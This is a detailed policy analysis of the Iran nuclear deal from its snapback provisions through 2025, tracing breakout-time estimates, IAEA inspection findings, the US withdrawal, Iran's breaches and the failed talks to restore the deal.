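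A party with a complaint would first take it to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once then had another 15 days, and the commission had five more to consider the board's opinion. If the complaint was still unresolved and the party considered the breach significant, it could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the resolution passed, six earlier resolutions on Iran would come back into force at the end of the 30 days. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the new resolution.

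The dispute stages add up to 35 days, and the Security Council's 30 days bring the total to 65. A full access dispute beforehand would raise it to 89 days. That would leave about nine months of a one-year breakout time, although the parties could agree to extend the early stages, and new sanctions would take further months to hurt.

Snapback was a poor tool against small breaches. Iran had stated in the text that it would treat the return of sanctions, even in part, as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. A government that used snapback over a few extra kilograms of uranium would probably lose the deal, and with it the limits that kept breakout time at a year. The text also let a dissatisfied party suspend only some of its commitments, but Iran's warning applied to that milder step as well. Snapback was also due to expire with the resolution in October 2025, ten years after Adoption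 Day.

### How the year would shrink

The limits had different lifetimes. If every party had kept to the deal and the IAEA had not cleared Iran's programme early, the limits would have eased in this order.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on conventional arms sales end |
| October 2023 | UN missile restrictions end; Iran seeks to ratify the Additional Protocol |
| January 2024 | Iran may start making up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors |
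| October 2025 | Resolution 2231 ends, and with it snapback and the procurement channel |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 IR-1s ends |
| January 2031 | The caps on stock and enrichment level end, as does the ban on enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of rotors and bellows ends |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate ends |

Snapback would expire three months before the centrifuge cap, so the six powers would lose their ability to restore UN sanctions over a veto just as breakout time was about to shrink.

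President Obama gave the best-known description of what would follow in an April 2015 interview with NPR. Asked about uranium that might still be in Iran when the deal expired, he replied that a "more relevant fear" was advanced centrifuges in years 13, 14 and 15, when breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*). He contradicted this in the same interview by saying that the deal was buying at least a year of breakout time for "13, 14, 15 years" (BTPM, 2015). The State Department said he had misspoken, but Republicans and Benjamin Netanyahu quoted the "almost down to zero" remark for months. In August Obama told NPR that after fifteen years breakout time would return to roughly its 2015 level, "a matter of months" (Michigan Public, *Obama: Iran Will Face Longer 'Breakout Time,' Though Not Indefinitely*,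 2015).

Outsiders could not check this in 2015, because the schedule for years 11 to 13 was in an enrichment plan that Iran had given to the IAEA in confidence. The Associated Press obtained the plan in July 2016, and Albright's group, the Institute for Science and International Security, then published its contents in *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). By the end of year 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s and run one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s. The institute estimated that this would raise Iran's capacity from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 14,600. With the stock still capped at 300 kg, tripling the capacity would cut breakout time from a year to four months.

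The State Department objected to alarming accounts of the plan. Its spokesman said that breakout time "does not go off a cliff" and would not halve by year 11 (CBS News' *AP: Confidential document eases Iran nuke constraints*). Both sides were right, since the plan had capacity growing at a roughly even rate, which implies a breakout time of about eight months at the end of year 11 and six at the end of year 12. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz also pointed out that the administration had promised a one-year minimum only for the first ten years (The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*). That matches the Lausanne fact sheet but not what Obama told NPR. Some supporters had also been too optimistic. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, had stated that limits in years 11 to 13 would keep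 Iran's overall capacity the same.

Critics produced shorter estimates. In *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, calculated a breakout time of about ten weeks from year 13 and under three weeks after year 16. It assumed that Iran would run every IR-6 and IR-8 it was allowed to make. The enrichment plan allowed only one full cascade of each by the end of year 13, so ten weeks was too short for that date.

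The estimate for year 16 is harder to dismiss because the cap on the stock would have expired by then. If Iran had built up enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb and had added no centrifuges since year 13, enriching the uranium to 90% would take about seven weeks. It would take one week if Iran had expanded its capacity to 100,000 SWU a year, as it had spoken of doing. *Uranium* contains conflicting estimates for year 15, some of two to three months and others of a few weeks. Obama's estimate of "almost down to zero" was therefore wrong for year 13, but it was a fair warning about what could happen soon after year 15.

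### What the critics wanted and the deal left out

Netanyahu objected that the deal delayed the danger without removing it, and that Iran could come close to building a bomb while obeying every rule. Obama accepted that the deal only delayed the danger, but asked why it was a bad deal to have a breakout time of a year for a long period and then return to a few months, if it was already a few months. Iran's government or its interests might change in the meantime, and inspectors would still be there. *Uranium* adds that without an agreement Iran could have expanded its program sooner, perhaps cutting its breakout time to weeks or days.

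That reply is strong if the alternative was no deal. It is weaker against people who thought more sanctions would have produced a better deal, a claim nobody could test. The return to a few months would also differ from 2013 because Iran would have better centrifuges, and it would have international approval for a large enrichment programme, which would make it harder for other governments to object to a plant that was growing on schedule.

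The JCPOA did not cover missiles. A footnote stated that the provisions of UN Security Council Resolution 2231 were not part of the deal, so the Joint Commission could not treat a missile launch as a breach. The resolution made most of its restrictions binding but only "called upon" Iran to avoid work on ballistic missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons", and only for eight years. Iran could answer that it had not designed its missiles for that purpose. It kept testing them, and in July 2016 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon reportedly told the Security Council that the tests were not consistent with the deal's "constructive spirit".

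Leaving missiles out of the deal did not affect breakout time, since missiles play no part in enriching uranium, but it did matter for the threat the deal was meant to reduce. Defenders preferred to treat missiles separately. The UN secretary-general took that position in 2018, when he urged governments to address other disputes without endangering the agreement (reported at a UN Security Council meeting that June). Henderson, a critic, quoted the former American diplomat William Burns calling the deal "the best of the available outcomes". Adding missiles would have meant asking Iran for another large concession, presumably in exchange for something else.

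The deal set a timetable for resolving questions about Iran's past weapons work. Iran had until 15 October 2015 to complete steps agreed with the IAEA, which would give its final assessment by 15 December. The six powers would then put a resolution to the IAEA's board "with a view to closing the issue". Critics thought this rewarded Iran for stalling, and the restrictions at Parchin support that view. A fuller account of the work would have helped outsiders estimate weaponisation time and helped inspectors identify which people and workshops to watch. But it would not have changed the enrichment limits, and US intelligence had concluded years earlier that Iran had the ability to build a bomb. The negotiators gave up some knowledge of the past to get control over the uranium, which seems defensible if the aim was a longer breakout time.

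Henderson also cited a German intelligence report that Iran's illicit buying of nuclear-related goods had continued at a high level in 2015. This was a bad sign, but the procurement channel did not open until January 2016, so the 2015 purchases do not show that Iran was evading it.

### What inspectors found

The IAEA reported these figures in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018), dated 24 May, sixteen days after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal.

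| Limit | Position in May 2018 |
|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz | No more than 5,060 |
| 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow | 1,026 installed and 18 stored on site |
| Enrichment up to 3.67% | Nothing above 3.67% |
| 202.8 kg of uranium (300 kg as gas) | 123.9 kg |
| 130 tonnes of heavy water | 120.3 tonnes |

Because the stock was well below its cap, Iran was slightly further from a bomb than the deal required. Using 123.9 kg instead of 202.8 kg in the calculation raises the enrichment time from 11.6 to 12.6 months. Iran had also not taken any IR-1 centrifuges out of storage to replace broken ones at Natanz. However, the stock figure reflects Joint Commission rulings on which material counted, and Albright's group had warned in 2016 that exemptions could become substantial.

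Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said an IAEA report was the eleventh to confirm Iran's full compliance, according to the Iranian news agency Tasnim (*IAEA Report Reaffirms Iran's Compliance with JCPOA*, 2018). The report itself sets out what inspectors measured and gives no verdict on compliance. The day after the American announcement, IAEA head Yukiya Amano said that Iran had kept its commitments and was under "the world's most robust nuclear verification regime" (Scoop's *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'*). The IAEA's 2018 figures support the second claim. Inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran, twice the effort of 2013, and had put some 2,000 seals on material and equipment.

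The clearest overrun involved heavy water, which some reactors use to sustain a chain reaction with natural uranium. Iran exceeded the limit in the deal's first months, and the United States then bought some of the surplus. Critics complained that Washington was paying Iran for a violation, while the White House replied that the purchase removed material that might one day help a weapons programme. The deal defined the limit loosely, giving 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and requiring Iran to offer any excess for export, with no deadline for finding a buyer. Heavy water isn't used to enrich uranium, and Iran had no working reactor at Arak to put it in, so the overrun didn't change breakout time. It was still an early test of whether anyone would enforce a limit strictly, and the United States chose to buy surplus heavy water instead.

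Albright's group also complained in 2016 that Iran seemed to be making, or trying to make, more centrifuge parts than it needed for repairs. The deal allowed production "consistent with" Iran's enrichment plan but did not define the phrase. Spare parts would let Iran add centrifuges faster in a breakout.

In its 2018 report, the IAEA wrote that inspectors had visited every place they needed to see under the Additional Protocol, but that "timely and proactive cooperation" from Iran would help, implying that there had been delays. When the agency asked about Iran's plans for nuclear-powered ships, Iran answered that no facility would be involved for the first five years. The agency had verified the inputs to the breakout calculation at declared plants, but it was still evaluating whether Iran had any undeclared material and could not yet rule out a plant that the calculation did not include.

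US intelligence reached a similar view of the declared programme. In February 2018 it judged that the deal had extended the time Iran needed to make enough material for a weapon "from a few months to about one year", provided Iran kept to the main provisions (The Washington Times (2018)). It also said the deal had given inspectors better access. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, repeated the estimate on 29 January 2019 in the *2019 Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, nearly nine months after Trump's announcement. He added that Iran was not doing the key work needed to produce a nuclear device.

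Coats's figure carries weight because it contradicted the president he served. It is less useful as an independent check on the one-year estimate because he did not publish the calculation or say whether it counted the stored IR-2ms. The next day, in posts reproduced by The Iran Primer, Trump called the intelligence agencies "passive and naive" about Iran and suggested that they "go back to school". Coats had also reported that Iran was preparing, within the rules, to make more advanced centrifuges, and that its officials were threatening to break the limits if they did not get the trade and investment they had expected.

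## US withdrawal and Iran's first breaches, 2018–2020

President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA on 8 May 2018, while Iran was within every limit used to calculate breakout time. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) based his case on the deal's terms rather than on violations, arguing that it was so badly negotiated that Iran could comply fully and still be "on the verge of a nuclear breakout" before long. He called the expiry dates unacceptable and complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. The deal also left out missiles and Iran's support for armed groups abroad. A week earlier, Israel had published documents from Iran's old weapons programme, which Trump cited as proof that Iran had lied about wanting only peaceful nuclear energy.

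The complaint about breakout was fair for the early 2030s but not for 2018, when breakout time was still about a year. The Israeli documents concerned weapon design, so they were more relevant to weaponisation time than to breakout time. US intelligence had known about the programme for over a decade, but the documents showed that Iran had carefully preserved its results.

Britain, France and Germany spent the early months of 2018 trying to keep the United States in the deal. Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, described those talks that June in a speech reproduced in The Iran Primer's *State Department*. He said that the Europeans agreed the expiry dates were a real problem and disagreed only about how and when to solve it, and that the two sides got "surprisingly close" before the deadline for renewing sanctions waivers passed. Ford also acknowledged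 that Iran had not yet acted against its commitments, and he teased those who had predicted that it would race to enrich uranium as soon as the United States left.

### The twelve demands

Mike Pompeo, the new secretary of state, set out the terms for a replacement deal on 21 May (transcript in The Iran Primer, *Pompeo Issues Demands for New Iran Deal*). Three of his twelve demands were nuclear. Iran was to give a full account of its past weapons work, stop enriching uranium and close its heavy-water reactor, and let inspectors into any site in the country. The other nine covered missiles, detained foreigners, Iranian forces in Syria, and support for groups including Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis and the Taliban. In return, Pompeo offered to lift American sanctions, restore diplomatic relations and let Iran buy advanced technology.

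Ford described the nuclear aim as putting breakout "permanently out of reach". A ban on enrichment would have been easier to police than a limit, since a single working centrifuge would be a violation, but it would be hard to get Iran to accept one. Iran had refused to give up enrichment even under UN sanctions that Russia and China had voted for, and Pompeo was now asking for that and much else with less international support. *Pompeo Unveils Iran Strategy* (2018), a briefing from the Soufan Center, a security research group, judged that Tehran "certainly cannot accept" the demands. It added that Iran had developed missiles and expanded its regional influence even while international sanctions were crippling its economy.

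### Sanctions, and what Europe could not replace

American sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November 2018. They hit Iran's oil exports, banking and other industries, and threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. Pompeo later claimed that Iran had been exporting nearly 2.5 million barrels of oil a day before the campaign and now struggled to export a quarter of that (The Iran Primer's *Mike Pompeo on Iran*). The exact figure is doubtful, because he had every reason to present the campaign as a success and Iran disguised some of its shipments, but exports certainly fell by a very large amount.

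The European governments wanted Iran to keep getting the trade it had been promised. The EU forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions, but companies that had to choose between the Iranian and American markets chose the American one. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a clearing house that would let importers and exporters settle their accounts without sending money to or from Iran. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, was still discussing how to put it into practice that July, according to IRNA (2019), the Iranian state news agency. INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical supplies, in March 2020.

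In March 2020 the European Union told the IAEA's board that it had "fully upheld" its commitments, including the lifting of sanctions. This was true in the legal sense, because the EU's own sanctions stayed lifted. But Iran had bargained for oil sales and access to banking, and European governments could not order private firms to do business with it.

### Iran's steps, May 2019 to January 2020

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the US withdrawal. On 31 May 2019, the IAEA (2019) reported that it had counted no more than 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz and found no enrichment above 3.67%. By then Iran had taken 52 IR-1s out of storage, all to replace broken ones, as the deal allowed.

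On 8 May 2019, the anniversary of the American withdrawal, Iran announced its first step, which was to stop observing the caps on enriched uranium and heavy water. Days earlier the United States had ended the waivers that let some countries keep buying Iranian oil. It had also threatened sanctions on anyone who took Iran's surplus enriched uranium or stored its surplus heavy water, which made both caps harder to stay within. The Supreme National Security Council's *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019) presented the step as a right under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. Iran Watch's *Fact Sheet on Iran's Reduction of Some JCPOA Commitments* reproduces Iran's argument that its move should have surprised nobody, since President Rouhani had written a warning in June 2018 and Zarif had sent the EU's foreign policy chief sixteen letters.

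The remaining parties had 60 days to restore Iran's oil and banking business. If they did, Iran would resume its commitments "at the same time and to the same extent", Azernews reported. Otherwise, Iran would lift its limit on enrichment levels and resume building the Arak reactor. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said this would mean enriching to 20% at Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019).

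Iran's first breach was small. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA measured its stock at 205.0 kg of uranium, 2.2 kg above the cap. By the formula used earlier, that excess shortened breakout time by less than a day. A week later Iran told the IAEA that it was enriching to about 4.5%, and the agency's online monitors confirmed the same day that enrichment was above 3.67%.

In September Rouhani lifted the limits on centrifuge research. On the 7th, the IAEA (2019) found 22 IR-4 centrifuges, one IR-5, 30 IR-6 and three IR-6s (a variant of the IR-6) installed or being installed at the Natanz pilot plant. Iran also altered the pipework there so that it could keep the enriched uranium these machines produced, which the deal did not allow.

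Iran next brought uranium into the Fordow plant on 6 November and began enriching it three days later with two cascades of IR-1 centrifuges. By 22 January 2020 it was running all six cascades, a total of 1,044 centrifuges. The IR-1 was an old model, and Iran used it to enrich uranium to no more than 4.5%, but Fordow was the plant that would be hardest to bomb. Albright's group had also concluded, from the archive Israel seized and from inspectors' observations, that Iran originally designed Fordow to turn low-enriched uranium into weapon-grade material.

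On 5 January 2020, two days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, Iran declared that its programme was no longer subject to "any restrictions in the operational sphere", but said it would cooperate with inspectors as before. In March the IAEA reported that it had seen no change in Iran's nuclear work as a result of the declaration. On 14 January Britain, France and Germany referred Iran's breaches to the deal's dispute procedure under paragraph 36, which Iran had cited to justify the breaches. They did not trigger the snapback of UN sanctions. The United States tried to do so in August 2020, but nearly all the other members of the Security Council replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

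### How far breakout time fell

Just after the January declaration, a former American nuclear security official was asked for Iran's breakout time and answered, "I don't know, and neither does anyone else," referring to those speculating in public (Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*). Published estimates appeared within a few months. The table compares them with the earlier formula's result at each stage, using the IAEA's figures, 0.9 SWU a year for each IR-1, and tails of 0.3%.

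| Date | Stock (kg of uranium) | IR-1s enriching | Formula (months) | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 123.9 | 5,060 | 12.6 | About 12 months (US government) |
| 1 July 2019 | 205.0 | 5,060 | 11.6 | |
| Early November 2019 | 372.3 | 5,408 | 8.8 | |
| February 2020 | 1,020.9 | 6,104 | 3.7 | 3.1–4.6 months (Albright and Burkhard) |
| May–June 2020 | 1,571.6 | 6,104 | 3.6 | 3–6 months (Arms Control Association) |
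| November 2020 | 2,442.9 | 6,104 | 3.6 | |

The formula column treats all the uranium that the IAEA lists as "up to 4.5%" as enriched to 4.5%. It leaves out set-up time, stored machines, uranium below 2% and the advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant. Albright and Burkhard also left out the last two because they thought using either in a breakout would complicate the work without saving much time.

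Most of the drop in breakout time came between early November and mid-February, when Iran nearly tripled its stock of enriched uranium. More than a third of the increase was enriched to 2% or less, but the rest was enough that Iran would no longer have needed to make part of the material for a bomb from natural uranium.

Albright and Burkhard could not fully account for that winter's production. If all the new uranium was enriched to 4.5%, Iran had done about 600 SWU a month, but they expected only about 400 from its two main plants. They suggested that much of the uranium might have been less enriched, or that some might have come from the pilot plant. More speculatively, they suggested that Iran might have learned to run its IR-1s better from Russian help with separating other elements' isotopes at Fordow, a project under the deal. If so, breakout estimates based on the IR-1's past performance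 would be too long.

The formula's result hardly changes after February, even though the stock more than doubled by November, because Iran already had enough uranium for a first bomb. With the November stock, however, Iran could have enriched faster by leaving 2% uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3%, which in theory cuts the time to about two months. To get well below that, it needed more centrifuges or uranium enriched to a higher level.

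Under Iran's long-term enrichment plan, breakout time would have fallen to about four months in January 2029, at the end of the deal's year 13. It fell to that level in February 2020 instead, which was awkward for critics of the deal's expiry dates. A supporter of withdrawal could reply that in 2029 Iran would have reached this point legally, with its oil revenue intact and thousands of better centrifuges, while in 2020 it was poor and in breach of the deal. Iran's position did differ in these ways, but that is little help to someone who wanted more warning of a breakout.

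### Pressure or progress?

The Arms Control Association interpreted these steps as bargaining. On this reading, Iran had lost the benefits of the deal, so it dropped its own commitments in stages, announcing each step beforehand and saying it would reverse it. Iran also held back in ways that support this view. It had talked about enriching uranium to 20% but stopped at 4.5%. It had threatened to resume work on Arak's original design, but the IAEA found in November 2020 that it had not. The main plant at Natanz was still enriching with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, although thousands more were in monitored storage. Even the stock of enriched uranium was far below its 2013 level, as the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves* pointed out in November 2019.

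The continued inspections are the best evidence for this reading. Inspectors could enter Natanz and Fordow every day throughout 2019 and 2020. When the pandemic grounded commercial flights, the IAEA chartered aircraft to fly inspectors to Iran, and credited Iran and Austria with "exceptional cooperation" in making this possible. The pandemic would have given a government preparing to dash for a bomb an easy excuse to keep them out. But a government that wanted to use its programme as leverage needed somebody credible to report how fast it was growing, so the access shows that Iran was not breaking out at those plants but is weaker evidence of its long-term plans.

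The other reading is that Iran used the American withdrawal as cover for getting closer to a bomb. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that had opposed the deal, argued in its *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) that some of the violations were "not fully reversible". This is right about the centrifuge research, since Iran could ship out uranium and dismantle centrifuge cascades but could not undo what its engineers had learned. American officials later told the Congressional Research Service that even if Iran had returned to the JCPOA's limits, its breakout time would have been less than a year because of its experience with better centrifuges. Iran began gaining that experience in September 2019, though some of it dates from after 2020. By early 2020 it was also making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA did not have under continuous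 surveillance.

In early 2019 inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium at a site Iran had never declared. In a separate safeguards report in March 2020, the IAEA (2020) wrote that Iran was refusing access to two more locations, and stressed that its requests were unrelated to the JCPOA. Iran let inspectors in by the autumn, after the agency's board had rebuked it. The particles and the refusals both count against taking Iran's declarations on trust. But inspectors found the particles months before Iran's first announced breach, so they are evidence of earlier concealment rather than of how Iran reacted to sanctions.

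Albright and Burkhard worried more about how many IR-2m centrifuges Iran had made before the deal. It had prepared space for about 3,000 at Natanz and installed about 1,000, but nobody outside Iran knew how many more it had made. Albright and Burkhard updated their group's 2013 model of a secret plant with 3,000 of these machines and estimated a breakout time of about 3.1 months, though they had no evidence that such a plant existed.

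The record up to late 2020 looks more like bargaining than an attempt to build a bomb, mainly because Iran left so many faster options unused. But Iran could have been doing both. Cutting breakout time was useful as pressure only because it brought Iran closer to a weapon, and if the pressure failed, Iran would keep what it had gained. The clearest test would have been to offer the sanctions relief and see whether Iran returned to the deal's limits, but nobody tried this before the end of 2020.

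### Sabotage, a killing and a new law

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials called it sabotage, and suspicion fell on Israel. The explosion damaged Iran's ability to add advanced centrifuges, but it had little effect on breakout time at that point because the cascades already running underground and the uranium they had produced were unharmed. Iran was also moving equipment out of the pilot plant. By 9 November it had installed and connected a full cascade of IR-2m centrifuges in the underground plant, but had not yet fed gas into it.

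On 27 November attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran, and Iran blamed Israel. Fakhrizadeh was the physicist who had led the weapons programme before 2003, and Pompeo had named him in the speech that set out the twelve demands. His death may have lengthened weaponisation time if he knew things that others did not, but it did not reduce Iran's stock of centrifuges or uranium.

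Within days, Iran's parliament, which conservatives had controlled since that year's elections, passed a law ordering the atomic energy organisation to produce at least 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20% a year and to install 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges within three months. The law also ordered an end to the extra inspections Iran had accepted under the deal, unless the other parties restored Iran's oil and banking business within about two months. Rouhani's government opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy.

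The earlier steps had let Rouhani decide how fast to go. The law set quotas and deadlines, and it targeted the two limits that kept breakout time at three or four months. At 3.6 SWU a year each, another 1,000 IR-2ms would raise the capacity in the table by about two thirds and cut the November breakout figure from 3.6 months to 2.2. A year's quota of 20% uranium would be nearly enough for a bomb, and the IR-1s already running could finish enriching it in about a month. If the deadline on inspections passed without a settlement, outsiders would also lose much of their ability to monitor the workshops where Iran made its centrifuges.

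## Near-zero breakout time without a bomb, 2021–2025

Iran started carrying out the new law within weeks. According to The Iran Primer's *Timeline*, a chronology of IAEA reports, the agency confirmed on 4 January 2021 that Iran was enriching uranium to 20% at Fordow, in cascades it had rearranged for the purpose. By mid-June Iran said it had made 108 kg of the year's 120 kg quota.

On 11 April 2021 an explosion hit the enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran called sabotage. Two days later Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60%, and it began that week at the Natanz pilot plant. No other state without nuclear weapons was producing uranium at that level, and Britain, France and Germany said that Iran had no credible civilian need for it. Uranium at 60% needs very little further enrichment to reach weapon-grade, so from then on the size of the 60% stock largely determined Iran's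 breakout time.

### What inspectors could no longer see

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor as head of the IAEA, had negotiated a stopgap in Tehran. The agency's cameras would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings. It would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions and delete them if not.

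The arrangement soon deteriorated. In June 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one camera and damaged another at Karaj, a workshop near Tehran that made centrifuge parts. Iran kept inspectors out of the workshop for months. In December it agreed to let them replace the cameras but not view the footage, and by the end of January it had moved the work to Isfahan. In June 2022 the IAEA's board voted 30 to 2 to criticise Iran over unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras. It let the agency reinstall a few in 2023, but the Wisconsin Project notes that inspectors still could not see the recordings from the centrifuge workshops.

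Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in force, so inspectors kept visiting Natanz and Fordow, though no longer every day. They could not verify the whole enriched stock on any given date and had to accept Iran's estimates for uranium still inside the centrifuges. But they verified all of the 60% uranium as Iran detached each cylinder from the cascades, according to the IAEA's report of 31 May 2025. They also still caught small anomalies, such as the particles enriched to 83.7% that they found at Fordow in January 2023. They later verified that Iran had not accumulated any uranium above 60%.

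The published figures for the 60% stock are therefore good. But the IAEA lost count of Iran's centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and it wrote in 2025 that it would never be able to restore that knowledge. This mattered more as the stock grew. The cascade of 170 IR-6s in the earlier example could enrich a bomb's worth of 60% uranium to weapons grade in 22 days. The Wisconsin Project allows about one square metre of floor for each centrifuge, so that cascade would fit in a building of a few hundred square metres. Iran would still have had to take the uranium from a place that inspectors visited, and they would have found it missing, but they would not have known where to look for it or how many centrifuges were there.

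### The stock grows and the estimates stop moving

The table gives the 60% stock in kilograms of uranium. The figures come from IAEA reports, several of them via The Iran Primer, The Media Line's *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stockpile Surpasses Accord Limits, UN Watchdog Reports* and Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025). The third column divides the stock by 42 kg, the amount of 60% uranium that contains one significant quantity.

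| Date | 60% stock (kg) | Bombs' worth | Breakout estimates from about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 6.5 (Iran's figure) | 0.2 | |
| May 2022 | 43.1 | 1.0 | As little as one week (State Department official, March); zero (Albright and Burkhard) |
| February 2023 | 87.5 | 2.1 | About 12 days (Pentagon); under two weeks (General Milley, March) |
| May 2023 | 114.1 | 2.7 | |
| August 2023 | 121.6 | 2.9 | 12 days (Institute for Science and International Security) |
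| October 2023 | 128.3 | 3.1 | |
| February 2024 | 121.5 | 2.9 | |
| May 2024 | 142.1 | 3.4 | |
| Late 2024 | 182 | 4.3 | |
| February 2025 | 274.8 | 6.5 | |
| May 2025 | 408.6 | 9.7 | "Probably less than one week" (Defense Intelligence Agency) |

The best-known estimate came from Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official. He told a House committee in February 2023 that breakout would have taken Iran about 12 months in 2018 but would now take "about 12 days", as Good Morning America reported. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's group, also estimated 12 days that September, assuming that Iran would use 40 kg of its 60% enriched uranium and three or four advanced cascades (Bernard, in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*). The formula gives a running time of about a week for three IR-6 cascades, so set-up and ordinary losses would account for the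 remaining days.

Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew unevenly. In the middle of 2023 Iran cut production to about 3 kg a month and diluted some of what it had, but by the end of the year production was back to about 9 kg a month. On 5 December 2024 it began feeding two IR-6 cascades at Fordow with 20% uranium instead of 5%, which raised output there to more than 34 kg a month, enough for one bomb about every five weeks. Iran could not have kept up that pace, because it was using up its 20% stock. In May 2025 it had 274.5 kg left, which would have run out in less than three months at the rate it was falling. By 13 June, the first full day of Israel's strikes, the 60% stock had reached an estimated 440.9 kg, according to *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (Liechtenstein, 2025).

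The breakout estimates in the last column of the table hardly change, while the uranium stockpile in the second column grows more than ninefold. The State Department official's estimate in March 2022 was even shorter than Kahl's a year later, when Iran had far more material. Breakout time covers only the first bomb, and by 2022 that bomb needed so little further enrichment that extra uranium could not shorten the time much. The Wisconsin Project put the combined output of Natanz and Fordow in May 2025 at about 130 SWU a day and the enrichment work for one bomb at 96 SWU. In theory, that is less than a day of enrichment, which suggests that preparation accounted for most of an estimate of several days.

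The time needed to produce material for five bombs was much more informative. It was at least three and a half years with the 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges in the Wisconsin Project's earlier estimate. In June 2022 Albright and Burkhard put it at six months. By September 2023 their group expected that Iran could produce enough for six bombs in the first month of a breakout, and in June 2025 the Wisconsin Project thought enough for five might take about a week. The two groups assume different amounts of uranium per bomb, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but that difference is far too small to explain the fall.

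### The attempt to restore the deal

Joe Biden became president in January 2021 wanting to return to the JCPOA, which offered a chance to test whether Iran would reverse its steps in exchange for sanctions relief. According to FDD's chronology, the parties held six rounds of indirect talks between April and June 2021, while Rouhani was still president. Ebrahim Raisi, a conservative, won the election that June. The talks were still unfinished in February 2022, when the State Department said that only "a few weeks" remained to reach an understanding.

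The negotiators disagreed about which American sanctions were inconsistent with the deal and about how Iran should return to the deal's limits (Iran International's *US Officials*). The uranium was easier to deal with than the centrifuges, since Iran could ship it out or dilute it. Iran had been running advanced centrifuges for over two years, and attacks had destroyed some of the old IR-1s that the deal allowed, so Iran's negotiators could argue that going back to IR-1s was impractical.

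In August 2022 the European Union proposed a draft text. On the 29th Raisi said that talk of an agreement would be "meaningless" unless the IAEA closed its investigation of the uranium traces. Grossi had said a week earlier that the agency would not drop the investigation for political reasons. American officials blamed Iran for rejecting the draft. In remarks collected in The Iran Primer's *Comments*, Antony Blinken, by then secretary of state, said repeatedly in 2023 that Iran "either couldn't or wouldn't" do what was necessary and that the JCPOA was no longer the focus. This is the American account, and Iran could fairly ask what a restored deal was worth if the next American president could leave it again. But Raisi had publicly set a condition that Washington could not meet by itself, because the IAEA controlled the investigation.

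### How much time a restored deal would have bought

Late in 2021 American officials concluded that a restored deal would give a breakout time of less than a year, even with every original limit back in place, because Iran had gained experience with better centrifuges, but they still thought the deal worth having. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official cited by the Congressional Research Service, said that without this experience Iran would probably have relied on its less efficient machines in a breakout. The original estimate of twelve months had left out the IR-2m centrifuges in storage, but by 2022 nobody could reasonably assume that Iran would leave its advanced centrifuges there.

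The fullest public calculation, by JINSA, put breakout time at about six months. In *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, Misztal and Ruhe (2022) counted about 1,850 advanced centrifuges in use, with the combined capacity of some 8,000 IR-1s. The deal would have let Iran store these machines. The formula gives a similar result to JINSA's. Adding the stored machines to the 5,060 permitted IR-1s cuts the enrichment time from 11.6 months to 4.5, and five weeks of reinstalling and rearranging brings the total to a little under six months. If Iran first completed the expansion it had announced, JINSA's steps add up to 19 weeks, or about four and a half months.

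Misztal and Ruhe wanted the United States to insist that Iran destroy its advanced centrifuges or ship them abroad. In theory, that would have restored most of the lost breakout time. But Iran's engineers would have kept their knowledge, as Robert Einhorn pointed out, and could have built replacements faster than in 2015. The plan also depended on knowing how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors had been unable to establish that since February 2021, so Iran could have handed over every centrifuge the IAEA had seen and kept others.

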